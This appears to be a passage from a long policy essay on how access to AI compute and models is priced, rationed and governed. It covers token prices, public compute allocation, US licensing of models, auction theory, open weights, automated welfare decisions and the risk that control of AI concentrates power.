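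Tokens became much cheaper over the same year. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, attributes this to cheap open-source models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Better software can also lower the cost of a token while chip rents rise. If the rent on a chip rises from $6.38 to $8.92 an hour but its output goes from 10 million to 20 million tokens an hour, the cost of a million tokens falls from 64 cents to 45 cents. Phillips thinks AI companies' costs exceed their prices by a growing margin. If so, today's prices may not last.

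In November 2026, paid token use rose 79% in a month while the average price fell 39%, so spending rose 8%, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). By Song's test, that puts the curvature of demand slightly below 1. But one month is weak evidence, and the average price also falls when customers switch to cheaper models.

The electricity supply would allow far more output. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) estimates that AI data centres in the United States may use up to 326 terawatt-hours in 2028. At 0.0005 watt-hours a token, that would produce about 225,000 tokens, or 169,000 words, a day for every person on Earth. Training takes perhaps a third of AI's electricity, which would cut the figure to about 150,000 tokens, but more efficient chips would raise it.

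Litowitz and colleagues estimate that AI use in mid-2024 averaged about 125 tokens a day per person, roughly a paragraph. The electricity AI used that year could have supported 44,500 tokens a day per person, so they conclude that a shortage of installed chips was the limit. The 2024 figure is long out of date, since Google alone was processing about 980 trillion tokens a month by mid-2025, or some 4,000 a day per person, though this count may include input as well as output. Other bottlenecks could follow, because Nvidia releases new chips about every two years but a new copper mine takes 15 to 20 years.

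### How companies ration their models

Most people's access depends on what they pay. When OpenAI launched a $200-a-month version of ChatGPT in December 2024, it already offered a $20 version and a free one. Subscriptions usually come with a usage limit, which works like a points budget within each plan. A lawyer and a student who pay the same fee get the same allowance, but the lawyer can easily afford a bigger plan.

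Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* points out that a provider can change the usage allowance in a subscription. If a £20 subscription covers 400 answers a month and the company cuts that to 250, the price per answer rises from 5p to 8p although the fee stays the same.

Companies offer some models only to users they have vetted. In April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations, including Apple and Microsoft, early use of a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber scheme lets security researchers verify their identity to get fuller use of its models. Selling such a model to the highest bidder would be reckless, because a criminal gang might pay more for it than the volunteers who maintain a popular web server. Condorelli's analysis of sellers who want to reach people with a particular trait supports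 looking at who applicants are. But vetting takes time, and a company will find it easier to approve Microsoft than a programmer who maintains important software alone.

### Time on public computers

Academics who can't pay market rates usually apply for time on publicly funded computers. *FAIR-Compute* (Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), a study of how Britain allocates this time, draws on interviews with operators and officials at seven organisations. It concludes that the work of reviewing applications, more than a lack of hardware, limits how far the system can grow. DiRAC, a service for physicists and astronomers, assesses about 67 applications a round and judges the science separately from the need for computing. Operators reported that reviews take 60 to 100 hours of staff time and that applicants wait months for a decision.

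DiRAC gives successful applicants credits that expire every quarter, whereas Feeding America's food banks can save their shares. DiRAC also follows up with teams that use less than half of a small allocation or less than 80% of a large one. These rules discourage hoarding, but they may also encourage teams to run calculations they don't need.

A program called a scheduler then puts the waiting jobs in order by giving each one a score. In simplified form:

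score = a × hours waited + b × unused part of the user's fair share

Administrators choose the weights a and b. If a is 1 and b is 20, a student who has used nothing starts with 20 points, and a laboratory that has used its whole share has to wait 20 hours to reach the same score. Zachariadis and colleagues tried many weights in simulations. No set was best for waiting times, fairness and machine use at once, so choosing the weights is a policy decision.

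The rule for ordering jobs matters only when the machines are busy. In simulations based on records from an American cluster that was about a quarter full, every rule gave nearly the same results. With a busier artificial workload, jobs waited 113 minutes on average if the computer ran them in order of arrival, and 81 minutes if it took their size into account.

Users also ask for more than they need. They request extra time because the computer may stop a job that runs over. Most services charge for the capacity a job reserves, even if the job doesn't use it. A researcher who reserves eight chips and uses two prevents others from using the remaining six.

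Operators and users did not agree on what a fair allocation is. Some would give priority to the best science, some to whoever paid for the machines and some to national goals, while others wanted equal access. The survey of users had only ten responses, mostly from people who support researchers, so it can't show how common each view is. Early-career researchers and people in fields that are new to large-scale computing face the highest barriers, including complicated applications and unfamiliar software.

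These grants provide time on chips. They don't provide the best closed models, which companies run on their own machines.

### When the government decides

Since June 2026, the US government has also influenced who gets the newest models and when. That month's executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before their release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as a licensing system in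 practice.

Anthropic's customers had no access to the two models for 19 days, however much they needed them or would have paid. The old hearings for radio licences were slow, but applicants could at least argue their case. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026) reports that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November. Some secrecy may be justified, since a detailed list of dangerous abilities could help attackers. But developers and their customers can't plan for a standard they haven't seen.

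In November the US government also introduced rules limiting the use of advanced chips by data centres that serve Chinese customers. Sizov quotes the head of a cloud company, who estimated that this might free about a gigawatt of computing for other users and thought that was too little to cause a glut. On-demand chip rents dipped once and then recovered.

### Auctions that harm the loser

An auction works badly when the thing for sale lets the winner hurt the losers. Philippe Jehiel, Benny Moldovanu and Ennio Stacchetti analysed this problem in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (1996).

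Suppose a developer offers an exclusive licence for its best model to two rival banks. The winner would gain 10, and the other bank would lose 12 as customers left. Each bank would therefore bid up to 22 to win instead of lose. The winner gains 10 but pays 22, so both banks end up 12 worse off. Even before the payment, the licence leaves the banks 2 worse off in total. The high bids come from fear of losing, so they don't show that selling the licence does any good.

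The developer could earn more by selling nothing. It could ask each bank for 12 and warn that if either refuses, the other will get the licence for free. Both would pay, for a total of 24. Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti prove that when the harm to losers is much larger than the gain to the winner, a seller does best by collecting payments and keeping the item.

An AI model is usually useful in itself, so suppose each bank would gain 3 if both had it. The developer could use the same threat to sell to both:

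| What the developer does | Banks' gains before paying | Developer collects | Each bank ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auctions one licence | 10 and −12 | 22 | −12 |
| Takes payment to sell none | 0 and 0 | 24 | −12 |
| Sells to both | 3 and 3 | 30 | −12 |

The developer earns most by selling to both banks, so a company with a generally useful model has a reason to sell it widely. If the model were useful only for beating the other bank, the developer would earn most by keeping it off the market. The banks end with −12 in every case, because each will pay almost any price that leaves it no worse off than if only its rival had the licence. Competition between developers would protect the banks, because losing this licence would cost a bank very little if another company sold an equally good model.

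### When one side has the better agent

Experiments suggest that people with weaker agents lose out in negotiations. Tomašev and colleagues cite preliminary work by Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues, *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), in which AI models haggled over consumer products as buyers and sellers. More capable models got better deals for their users, and some agents overspent or accepted unreasonable offers.

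In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees. People whose agents ran on a stronger model got better deals, and those with the weaker one didn't seem to notice. Customers who don't notice such a gap have little reason to demand a better model.

Suppose a buyer would pay up to £1,000 for a used car and the seller would accept £700. If equally good AI agents negotiate for them, they settle on £850. An agent that is better than its opponent moves the price £50 in its own side's favour, so upgrading is worth £50 to each side whatever the other does. If the better agent costs £30, both sides buy it, settle on £850 again and are each £30 poorer. This is the same kind of race as the one between the two households with showy cars. The upgrades would be worth their price to the two sides together only if better agents also found deals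 that weaker ones missed, for example by noticing that the seller has spare winter tyres and the buyer needs some.

Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to negotiate faster and far more often than people can. Someone who lost £2 on each of 500 small purchases would lose £1,000 a year. But the experiments used 2025 models, and if cheap models become good enough at bargaining, a better model may gain its user very little.

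### Giving everyone some compute

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested in a 2024 podcast interview that everyone might receive a slice of the compute behind a future model, which they could use, sell or donate. An allowance of 225,000 tokens a day, the figure in *Photons = Tokens*, comes to 82 million tokens a year. Ornn estimates that running *open-weight models*, which anyone can download and run, costs $0.12 to $0.35 per million tokens on rented chips that are never idle. At that rate, the allowance would cost about $10 to $29 a year per person, or $80 billion to $230 billion for the whole world. The real cost would be higher, because chips do sit idle and such a large purchase would push up rents.

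Reading 169,000 words takes about 11 hours, so few people would use the whole allowance directly. Most of it would go to agents working in the background.

Many people would be better off with cash than with a free AI allowance of the same value. Song shows that recipients do at least as well with cash as with an allowance they can't resell, because they can always spend the cash on AI. However, an allowance is the cheapest way to guarantee that everybody uses some minimum amount. If people can resell it, it becomes an income that depends on chip rents. An allowance that sold for £500 a year during a shortage might sell for £5 after better software ended the shortage, though its owner could then buy AI very cheaply.

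Giving everyone a computing allowance doesn't remove the advantage of those who can buy more. If everyone gets 100 hours of computing and an investment fund buys another million, the fund still has far more. Equal token budgets for agents would prevent this gap only if nobody could buy extra computing elsewhere, but people could rent chips abroad.

### A duty to serve everyone

A *common carrier*, such as a railway or telephone company, must serve every paying customer on the same terms. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue for applying this kind of rule to the parts of the AI industry that have few competitors.

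A duty like this would stop the developer from threatening the two banks with an exclusive deal, but the developer could still profit from their rivalry. If it offered both the same price, it could charge just under 10. Either bank would buy at that price even if it expected the other not to, and would be even more willing if it expected the other to buy. Both would end up paying almost 10 for access that is worth only 3 to each when both have it. A common-carrier rule therefore also needs a limit on the price. At a price of 1, each bank would gain 2.

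Limiting the price brings back rationing when chips are short. It also leaves less money for building data centres, just when more of them would help. The rule makes more sense for a company with a lasting advantage than for one that charges high prices because of a temporary shortage.

### Publishing the weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can withdraw the model or cut its users' allowance. Ornn compared 11 open-weight models with eight closed ones and found that the cheapest suitable open model cost about a fifth as much per task as a comparable closed model. A model that everyone can run gives nobody an advantage, so the two banks would have no reason to bid against each other for it.

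Publishing a model doesn't give people the chips to run it. The largest models need many chips, so a small charity would have to rent some or pay a hosting company. Developers also have a reason to keep their best model private while it earns money. Everyone might then have a good model while only paying customers have the best one.

### The case for restriction

If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, the company can change it, ban some users or switch it off. Once a model's weights are published, nobody can recall them, and users can remove the model's safeguards. In *BadLlama* (2023), Pranav Gade and colleagues undid the safety training of a version of Meta's Llama 2 model for less than $200.

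The risk of publishing a model depends on what criminals can already do without it. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that researchers should measure the risk a model adds beyond existing tools such as search engines, and that most studies hadn't done so. Suppose publishing a model would benefit 10 million people by £10 each, a total of £100 million, but could help someone carry out an attack costing £50 billion. Publishing is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of the attack by less than 0.2 percentage points. Nobody can measure a change that small, so officials and developers have to rely on judgement. The added risk has grown since the paper was published, because the best models can now find and exploit flaws in real software.

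A model that can find software flaws helps defenders as well as attackers, which is an argument for delaying public access instead of banning it permanently. If the people who maintain a program need six weeks to find and fix the flaws that a new model can spot, giving them the model six weeks early protects the program's users. Delaying public access for another year would add little protection for those users, although it would still protect hospitals with old equipment that nobody updates. The case for lasting restriction is stronger when a model can help someone make a pathogen, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer than fixing a program.

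Restricting access also gives an advantage to those who have it. A bank in a vetted programme could use the model to protect its systems, but it might also use it to build better products than a bank outside the programme. The excluded bank would be harmed like the loser in the auction example. The developer could reduce this harm by allowing only defensive work and setting a date when everyone gets access. Neither condition is easy to enforce, since the same skills can be used to find flaws to fix or to exploit.

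Universal allowances are compatible with these restrictions, because a company can give everyone free use of a model that refuses to help with attacks. A duty to serve everyone is also compatible if the law lets companies refuse dangerous requests, as railways refuse undeclared explosives. Publishing the weights of the most capable models is incompatible, because people can then remove the refusals. Publishing older models is much easier to defend, because once criminals can get equally capable tools elsewhere, releasing another adds little danger and still benefits people who can't afford the newest model.

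## How control of allocation can concentrate power

An AI developer that can cut off a customer's access to its best model has power over that customer. A housing office has similar power over people waiting for flats, and an auctioneer over everyone who bids. This power is much larger when people can neither check what whoever controls the allocation does nor go elsewhere.

### An auctioneer who misreports the bids

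When the city auctioned two homes among four households, A and B each paid C's losing bid of £50,000. Only C and the city knew C's bid, so an official could have told the winners that the highest losing bid was £59,000. The city would have collected £118,000 instead of £100,000, and neither winner could have proved the lie, because another household might have bid £59,000. Publishing the price wouldn't have exposed it either, because C and D would each have assumed that the other had made that bid.

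Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, call an auction *credible* if the auctioneer can't gain by cheating in a way that every bidder could explain innocently. They prove that a seller who wants the highest possible revenue can have only two of the three properties in this table:

| Auction | Each bidder makes one sealed bid | Honest bidding is best | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner pays own bid | Yes | No | Yes |
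| Winner pays the highest losing bid | Yes | Yes | No |
| Price rises until one bidder is left | No | Yes | Yes |

The proof covers single-item sales in which only the winner pays and bidders' private valuations follow the same pattern. A winner who pays their own bid can't be misled about the price.

The rising-price auction is credible even if the auctioneer speaks to each bidder privately by phone. Suppose bidders' values range evenly from 0 to 100, and the last rival drops out at 60. The auctioneer could pretend the rival is still bidding and push the price to 70. But the remaining bidder's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 60 to 100, so a quarter of the time the bidder would quit and the sale would fail. The lie would bring in 52.5 on average, less than the certain 60 from stopping when the rival drops out.

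Some auctioneers break their own rules to charge winners more. Akbarpour and Li quote one from Connecticut who took bids by post and promised to charge the second-highest bid, but charged a trusting elderly customer the full amount he had bid on every lot. In 2017, an industry newsletter reported that some online advertising auctioneers raised their minimum prices after seeing the bids.

A seller can sometimes mislead bidders even when the winner pays their own bid. In *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions*, Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025) consider a seller who alone knows the lowest price they could accept. If Ben has bid £80 for a painting, the seller can tell Ana that the minimum price is £80, although it is really £50. Ana can't rule out that the seller needs that much, so she bids £85 instead of the £70 she had planned. Banchio and colleagues find that a rising-price auction still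 works when only the seller knows the minimum.

These models cover a single sale. An auctioneer who sells every week has a reputation to protect, and bidders who share what they were told may catch the auctioneer lying. Cheating is therefore most tempting where bidders don't know one another and have no other auction to go to.

### Google's advertising auctions

When a page loads on a website that sells advertising space, the site's ad server chooses which ad to show, often after an exchange has held an auction among advertisers. Google owned a leading ad server, DFP, a leading exchange, AdX, and AdWords, a tool that many advertisers use to bid. PPC Land's *Judge spares Google's ad exchange and rewrites its auction rules instead* puts Google's share of the ad-server market at 91%. In April 2025 Leonie Brinkema, a federal judge in Virginia, ruled that Google had illegally monopolised the markets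 for ad servers and exchanges and had unlawfully tied DFP and AdX together.

*A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) lists some of the rules Google used to favour itself. "First Look" let AdX buy an ad space before other exchanges could bid. "Last Look" let AdX see the best rival offer before making its own. Suppose a rival exchange offers £2 for a space that an AdX advertiser values at £3. Without Last Look, AdX might offer £2.50 to be safe. With it, AdX can offer £2.01, and the website gets 49p less.

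Google could profit from its ad auction rules without misreporting bids. Websites that disliked the rules mostly stayed, because Google's ad exchange, AdX, was their main route to the advertisers who used AdWords. When customers can't leave, an operator has less need to hide what it does.

The Justice Department and 17 states wanted Google to sell AdX, its ad exchange, and publish the code that picks the winning ad. Judge Brinkema rejected both requests on 2 September 2026, according to PPC Land's *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies*. She instead ordered Google to send AdX's bids to rival ad servers in real time, and banned First Look and Last Look for ads on ordinary websites. AdWords may no longer favour AdX. Google also agreed to disclose how its auctions work, according to the Department of Justice (2026).

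A monitor and a technical committee will check that Google complies. The order lasts six years, as Google had asked, but the court can extend it (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Ad Tech Monopoly Remedies Requires Behavioral Changes With Oversight*). Brinkema called a forced sale "neither realistic nor needed" and thought AI might soon disrupt this kind of advertising anyway.

The Department of Justice had warned in a brief that rules of this kind require Google to act against its own interests and make the court a permanent supervisor. Montoya adds that Google had a record of replacing old tactics with new ones, and that Brinkema refused most of the protections against retaliation that the plaintiffs wanted. The department left itself room to appeal, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*.

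The order may work, because websites can now reach Google's advertisers without using Google's ad server. But the court told Google to change its auctions more than three and a half years after the government sued in January 2023, and a company can earn a great deal from an unfair rule in that time.

### When software makes the decision

People who apply for benefits usually have even less choice than websites, because only one office can pay them. The Australian government's "Robodebt" scheme, which ran until 2019, compared the fortnightly income people had reported with their yearly income in tax records. Where the figures didn't match, the software divided the yearly income by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight.

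Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and lived on benefits for the other half. The yearly income is A$13,000, which averages A$500 a fortnight. The software would count that average as unreported income for the fortnights on benefits, and the agency would demand money back. The student would then have to find old payslips to disprove the debt.

When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully demanded at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of that amount.

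Private landlords use automated decisions too. In 2021 Mary Louis applied for a flat in Massachusetts with a housing voucher and a good reference from her landlord of many years. The property manager turned her down because of a score from SafeRent, a tenant-screening company. The manager told her it didn't accept appeals and couldn't override the result. SafeRent later settled a lawsuit over its scores for about $2.3 million and agreed to stop scoring voucher holders for five years.

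Nobody used Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare debt scheme, to stay in office, and the courts eventually condemned it, so the link between careless software and political power is weak in a working democracy. A government that wanted to punish its opponents could still use the same method, refusing their applications one by one and presenting each refusal as the result of a calculation.

### Rents that buy more assets and influence

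The owner of something scarce can spend the rent or use it to buy more. In the interview with Patel, Trammell argued that people who never tire of accumulating wealth will save more than others and end up with most of it. Suppose two landowners each start with £10 million that earns 5% a year. Each year, one spends 4% of his wealth and the other spends 1%, and both reinvest the rest of their earnings. After a century, the first has about £27 million and the second about £505 million, or 95% of the total.

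This result depends on the owner earning 5% for a hundred years. Owners of compute earn a scarcity rent only while compute is scarce, as Song showed, and high rents encourage others to invent substitutes. Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever*, point out that neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates its market today, despite enormous early advantages. A substitute for a seafront is harder to invent, but land in most rich countries has many owners.

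Money also has to buy political influence before it becomes power over others. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared public opinion with government policy on 1,779 questions. Policy tended to follow the wishes of affluent Americans, while the wishes of average citizens had almost no independent effect.

J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien checked the same data in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017). Rich and middle-income people agreed on about 90% of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time, a much smaller advantage than the original study suggests. Neither study covers a society in which a few people own the machines that do most of the work.

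Ordinary owners can also use politics to protect a rent. William Fischel argues in *The Homevoter Hypothesis* (2001) that American homeowners vote to protect the value of their homes, often by opposing new building nearby. If the shortage of planning permission accounts for half the price of a £500,000 flat, its owner could lose £250,000 when the city allows more flats. Owners' influence here comes from their numbers, and people who don't yet live in the city lose out.

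### Living on payments from the state

Most people have some bargaining power because employers need their work and governments need their taxes. Imas told Patel that this is why he worries about a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. If people can no longer earn a living and have to rely on a cheque, he said, "it really matters who's in power".

Alaska's yearly dividend to residents, paid from a fund built on oil revenue, shows how easily a politician can cut such a payment. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money, reducing each resident's payment from about $2,050 to $1,022, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. Walker abandoned his campaign for re-election in 2018, but the state has paid less than the old formula promised in most years since. The cut was an annoyance to most Alaskans because they could still work, but it would have been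 a disaster for people with no other income.

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine extend this worry to everything a state does for its people. They compare AI with oil. A government that can live on oil money has less reason to educate its citizens or keep them healthy, and they expect governments and companies that can live on income from AI to lose interest in people in the same way.

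Suppose a government raises £80 billion a year from wages and £20 billion from other sources. A general strike would stop 80% of its income. If AI then cut the revenue from wages to £20 billion, and the government raised £380 billion from AI companies, a strike would stop only about 5%.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues more broadly that people could lose power without anyone seizing it. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people to work, create and govern. As AI takes over these roles, each system can drift away from what people want, and drift in one speeds up drift in the others. For example, companies that no longer need workers could use their profits to lobby for weaker rules and pay for AI-written media that defends those rules.

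The main evidence comes from oil-rich countries, and political scientists disagree about what it shows. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found no general tendency for oil and minerals to make them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil did hold back democracy after the 1970s, when many governments took control of production from foreign companies. If they are right, the danger of concentrated power is greatest when the state itself collects the rent.

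Goldstein and Salib rely on a similar distinction. The economist Hazem Beblawi's theory of *rentier states*, which Kulveit and colleagues use, covers governments that live on income from abroad and need only a few citizens to collect it. A government that taxes AI companies at home still needs their owners to cooperate, and the owners could refuse to pay or halt production. Under this argument, people who own AI have power, but someone who owns none and has no job has only a vote.

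Votes may be enough to make leaders serve the public while elections work. Suppose a leader has £100 billion to spend in a country of 50 million adults, and could use it for hospitals and roads worth £5,000 to each adult. A leader who needs 25 million votes could offer each supporter only £4,000 in cash, so hospitals and roads win more votes. A leader who needs only 50,000 officers and officials could give them £2 million each, so cash wins more support. Political scientists call this reasoning *selectorate theory*, and Goldstein and Salib point out that it doesn't depend on whether voters have jobs.

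Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, write that nearly every rich country already supports many people whose labour it doesn't consider valuable, especially the elderly. This is evidence that payments to such people can last. However, workers who pay for pensions expect to grow old themselves, while the owners of AI companies may never expect to need a basic income.

These replies are weakest if AI also replaces soldiers and police. A ruler today needs thousands of people to carry out an order to fire on a crowd, and they can refuse. Goldstein and Salib answer that cheap new weapons might also make citizens more dangerous to governments, and that AI agents might have demands of their own. Both possibilities are speculative, and either would make a country unpleasant to live in.

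### Who controls Anthropic

Owning part of an AI company doesn't necessarily bring any control over it. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, its plan gave public shareholders almost no say, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold the company's stock, elects most of the board. On almost everything else, one special share, which the seven co-founders hold through their own company, carries 50.1% of the votes.

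If a government bought a fifth of the remaining votes for its citizens, they would have about 10% of the total, and all the outside shareholders together still could not outvote the founders. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing the special vote. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

This structure could help Anthropic turn down profitable but dangerous work, because shareholders who want higher profits can't replace the board. It also requires the public to trust a few founders and trustees. The trust's power has no end date, though an amendment could change it.

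Outsiders can still limit what Anthropic's founders do. The US government made the company withdraw two models in June 2026, and customers who dislike its decisions can buy from OpenAI or Google.

### Competition and elections

Competition among AI developers limits the power of each, but it may not last. In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra describe fierce competition among the leading developers, but warn that the high fixed cost of developing models could leave only a few suppliers. They also warn that companies could use their hold on one part of the industry, such as cloud computing, to gain an advantage in another.

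Suppose a developer has to spend £20 billion a year on research and training, and earns £100 a year from each customer after the cost of serving them. It needs 200 million customers to break even, so a market of a billion customers has room for at most five such companies. If the fixed cost tripled, there would be room for only one. Cheap open-weight models make such concentration less likely, as long as someone keeps paying to develop them.

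Goldstein and Salib say a democracy could break up a monopoly if one emerged, as the United States did with Standard Oil. But American agencies have failed in all three of their recent attempts to break up major technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. Laws can change, but a company with enough money and influence can try to prevent that.

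Goldstein and Salib argue that adapting markets and democracy is safer than inventing new institutions. Markets still reveal what people want, and elections let voters remove a bad government without knowing in advance which policy is best. Goldstein and Salib compare today's pessimists with Marx, who predicted that industrial capitalism would collapse and didn't foresee the welfare state. However, the workers who won the welfare state could strike, and Drago and Laine argue that future workers may not have that option.

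Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that elections would need new rules, because if every AI agent could vote, whoever bought the most compute could create the most voters. They suggest denying the vote to agents that act for a particular person, since such an agent would only give that person a second vote. They also suggest capping the total share of votes held by AI systems with preferences of their own.

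### Rules and draws that outsiders can check

The city could have made its auction harder to rig by publishing every bid under a ticket number. If an official had replaced C's bid of £50,000 with £59,000, C would have noticed that the £50,000 bid was missing. But the official could have left C's bid alone and added a fifth, fake one, so the city would also need to prove that every bidder was real. Publishing the bids could also help colluding bidders, who could use the list to check whether anyone had broken their agreement.

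Bidders can also protect themselves with cryptography. In a design by Matheus Ferreira and Matthew Weinberg, each bidder first pays a deposit and publishes a code that fixes their bid without revealing it. Once all the codes are public, everyone reveals their bids. The seller can't invent a bid after seeing the others, and loses the deposit on any fake bid it doesn't reveal. *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026) describes later versions that have all three of Akbarpour and Li's properties under certain assumptions about bidders' values.

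A lottery is easier to check. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 homes. The city numbers them, publishes the list and then rolls a ten-sided die in public. Everyone whose number ends in the digit rolled wins a home. The city has to publish the list first, or officials could add their friends after seeing the result.

Openness also helps people find honest mistakes. In December 1969, American officials drew birthdays on live television to decide the order in which young men would be drafted for the Vietnam War. Lower numbers were called up first, and men born in December received an average number of about 122, compared with 201 for those born in January. Officials had loaded the capsules containing the dates month by month and mixed them badly. Statisticians spotted the pattern because the results were public.

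Publishing a rule for judging need is riskier than publishing a lottery's method, because applicants can adjust their answers to suit the rule. An agency could instead show the full rule to an independent auditor and give each applicant the reasons for the decision in their case.

### Audits, appeals and a choice of operator

An audit requirement helps only if someone enforces it. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from 18. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so nobody can tell how many of the other 373 were breaking it.

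Having a person review automated decisions reduces errors but does not eliminate them. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan used software that accused people of unemployment fraud. The state later reviewed 22,427 accusations that no employee had checked and found that 93% were wrong. Among accusations in which staff had played some part, about 44% were wrong. A reviewer who is rushed or assumes the computer is right may approve wrong decisions.

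Appeals can also correct one case and leave the rule in place. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard Australian benefit appeals, decided in five cases that Robodebt's averaging method was unlawful. The government didn't appeal to a higher court, which could have settled the question for everyone, and kept using the method on other people. Carney's decisions weren't public, so most of those people didn't know that anyone had won. An appeal system protects many more people if it publishes its decisions and makes the agency apply them to similar cases.

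Several operators are safer than one if they make their decisions separately. Suppose each of ten landlords wrongly rejects one good tenant in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all ten reject a given good tenant is one in ten billion. If they all use the same software and the same data, the chance is one in ten. A city with ten housing offices would have the same problem if one company supplied the software for all of them.

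### Shares instead of payments

None of these safeguards protects people whose income depends on a government that wants to cut it. Trammell and Ho compare proposals by how much control they give people over the machines and companies that produce the income. Basic income gives people the least control, since they can influence companies only by voting for politicians. A *sovereign wealth fund*, which owns assets for the public, lets the state vote as a shareholder and collect dividends wherever a company moves. *Universal basic capital* gives each person shares of their own.

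Andersen and Ross's findings on oil give reason to worry about sovereign wealth funds, because the state would again collect the rent itself. Personal shares are harder to take away, since a government would have to seize property rather than cut a budget. But Imas pointed out to Patel that somebody has to decide which shares people get. A portfolio of today's leading AI companies could become worthless if a robotics company overtook them. A fund of many companies reduces this risk. Trammell suggested that governments could buy the shares with money from a broad tax instead of seizing any particular company.

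People may also sell their shares. In 1992 Russia gave almost every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies. Many sold theirs cheaply, and managers and a few wealthy investors gained control of much of the country's industry. A ban on selling would prevent this, but it would also stop a family from raising money in an emergency. Shares without votes, or with as little influence as Anthropic's public shares, would provide an income without control.

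Trammell and Ho's most extreme option adds a "kill switch" that would let each citizen shut down a piece of valuable equipment. If ten million households each controlled an equal part of a country's computing capacity, one household acting alone would have almost no effect, but three million acting together could stop 30% of that capacity. This would restore something like the power to strike. It would also give hackers and hostile governments ten million switches to attack, and many households would probably sell theirs if they could.
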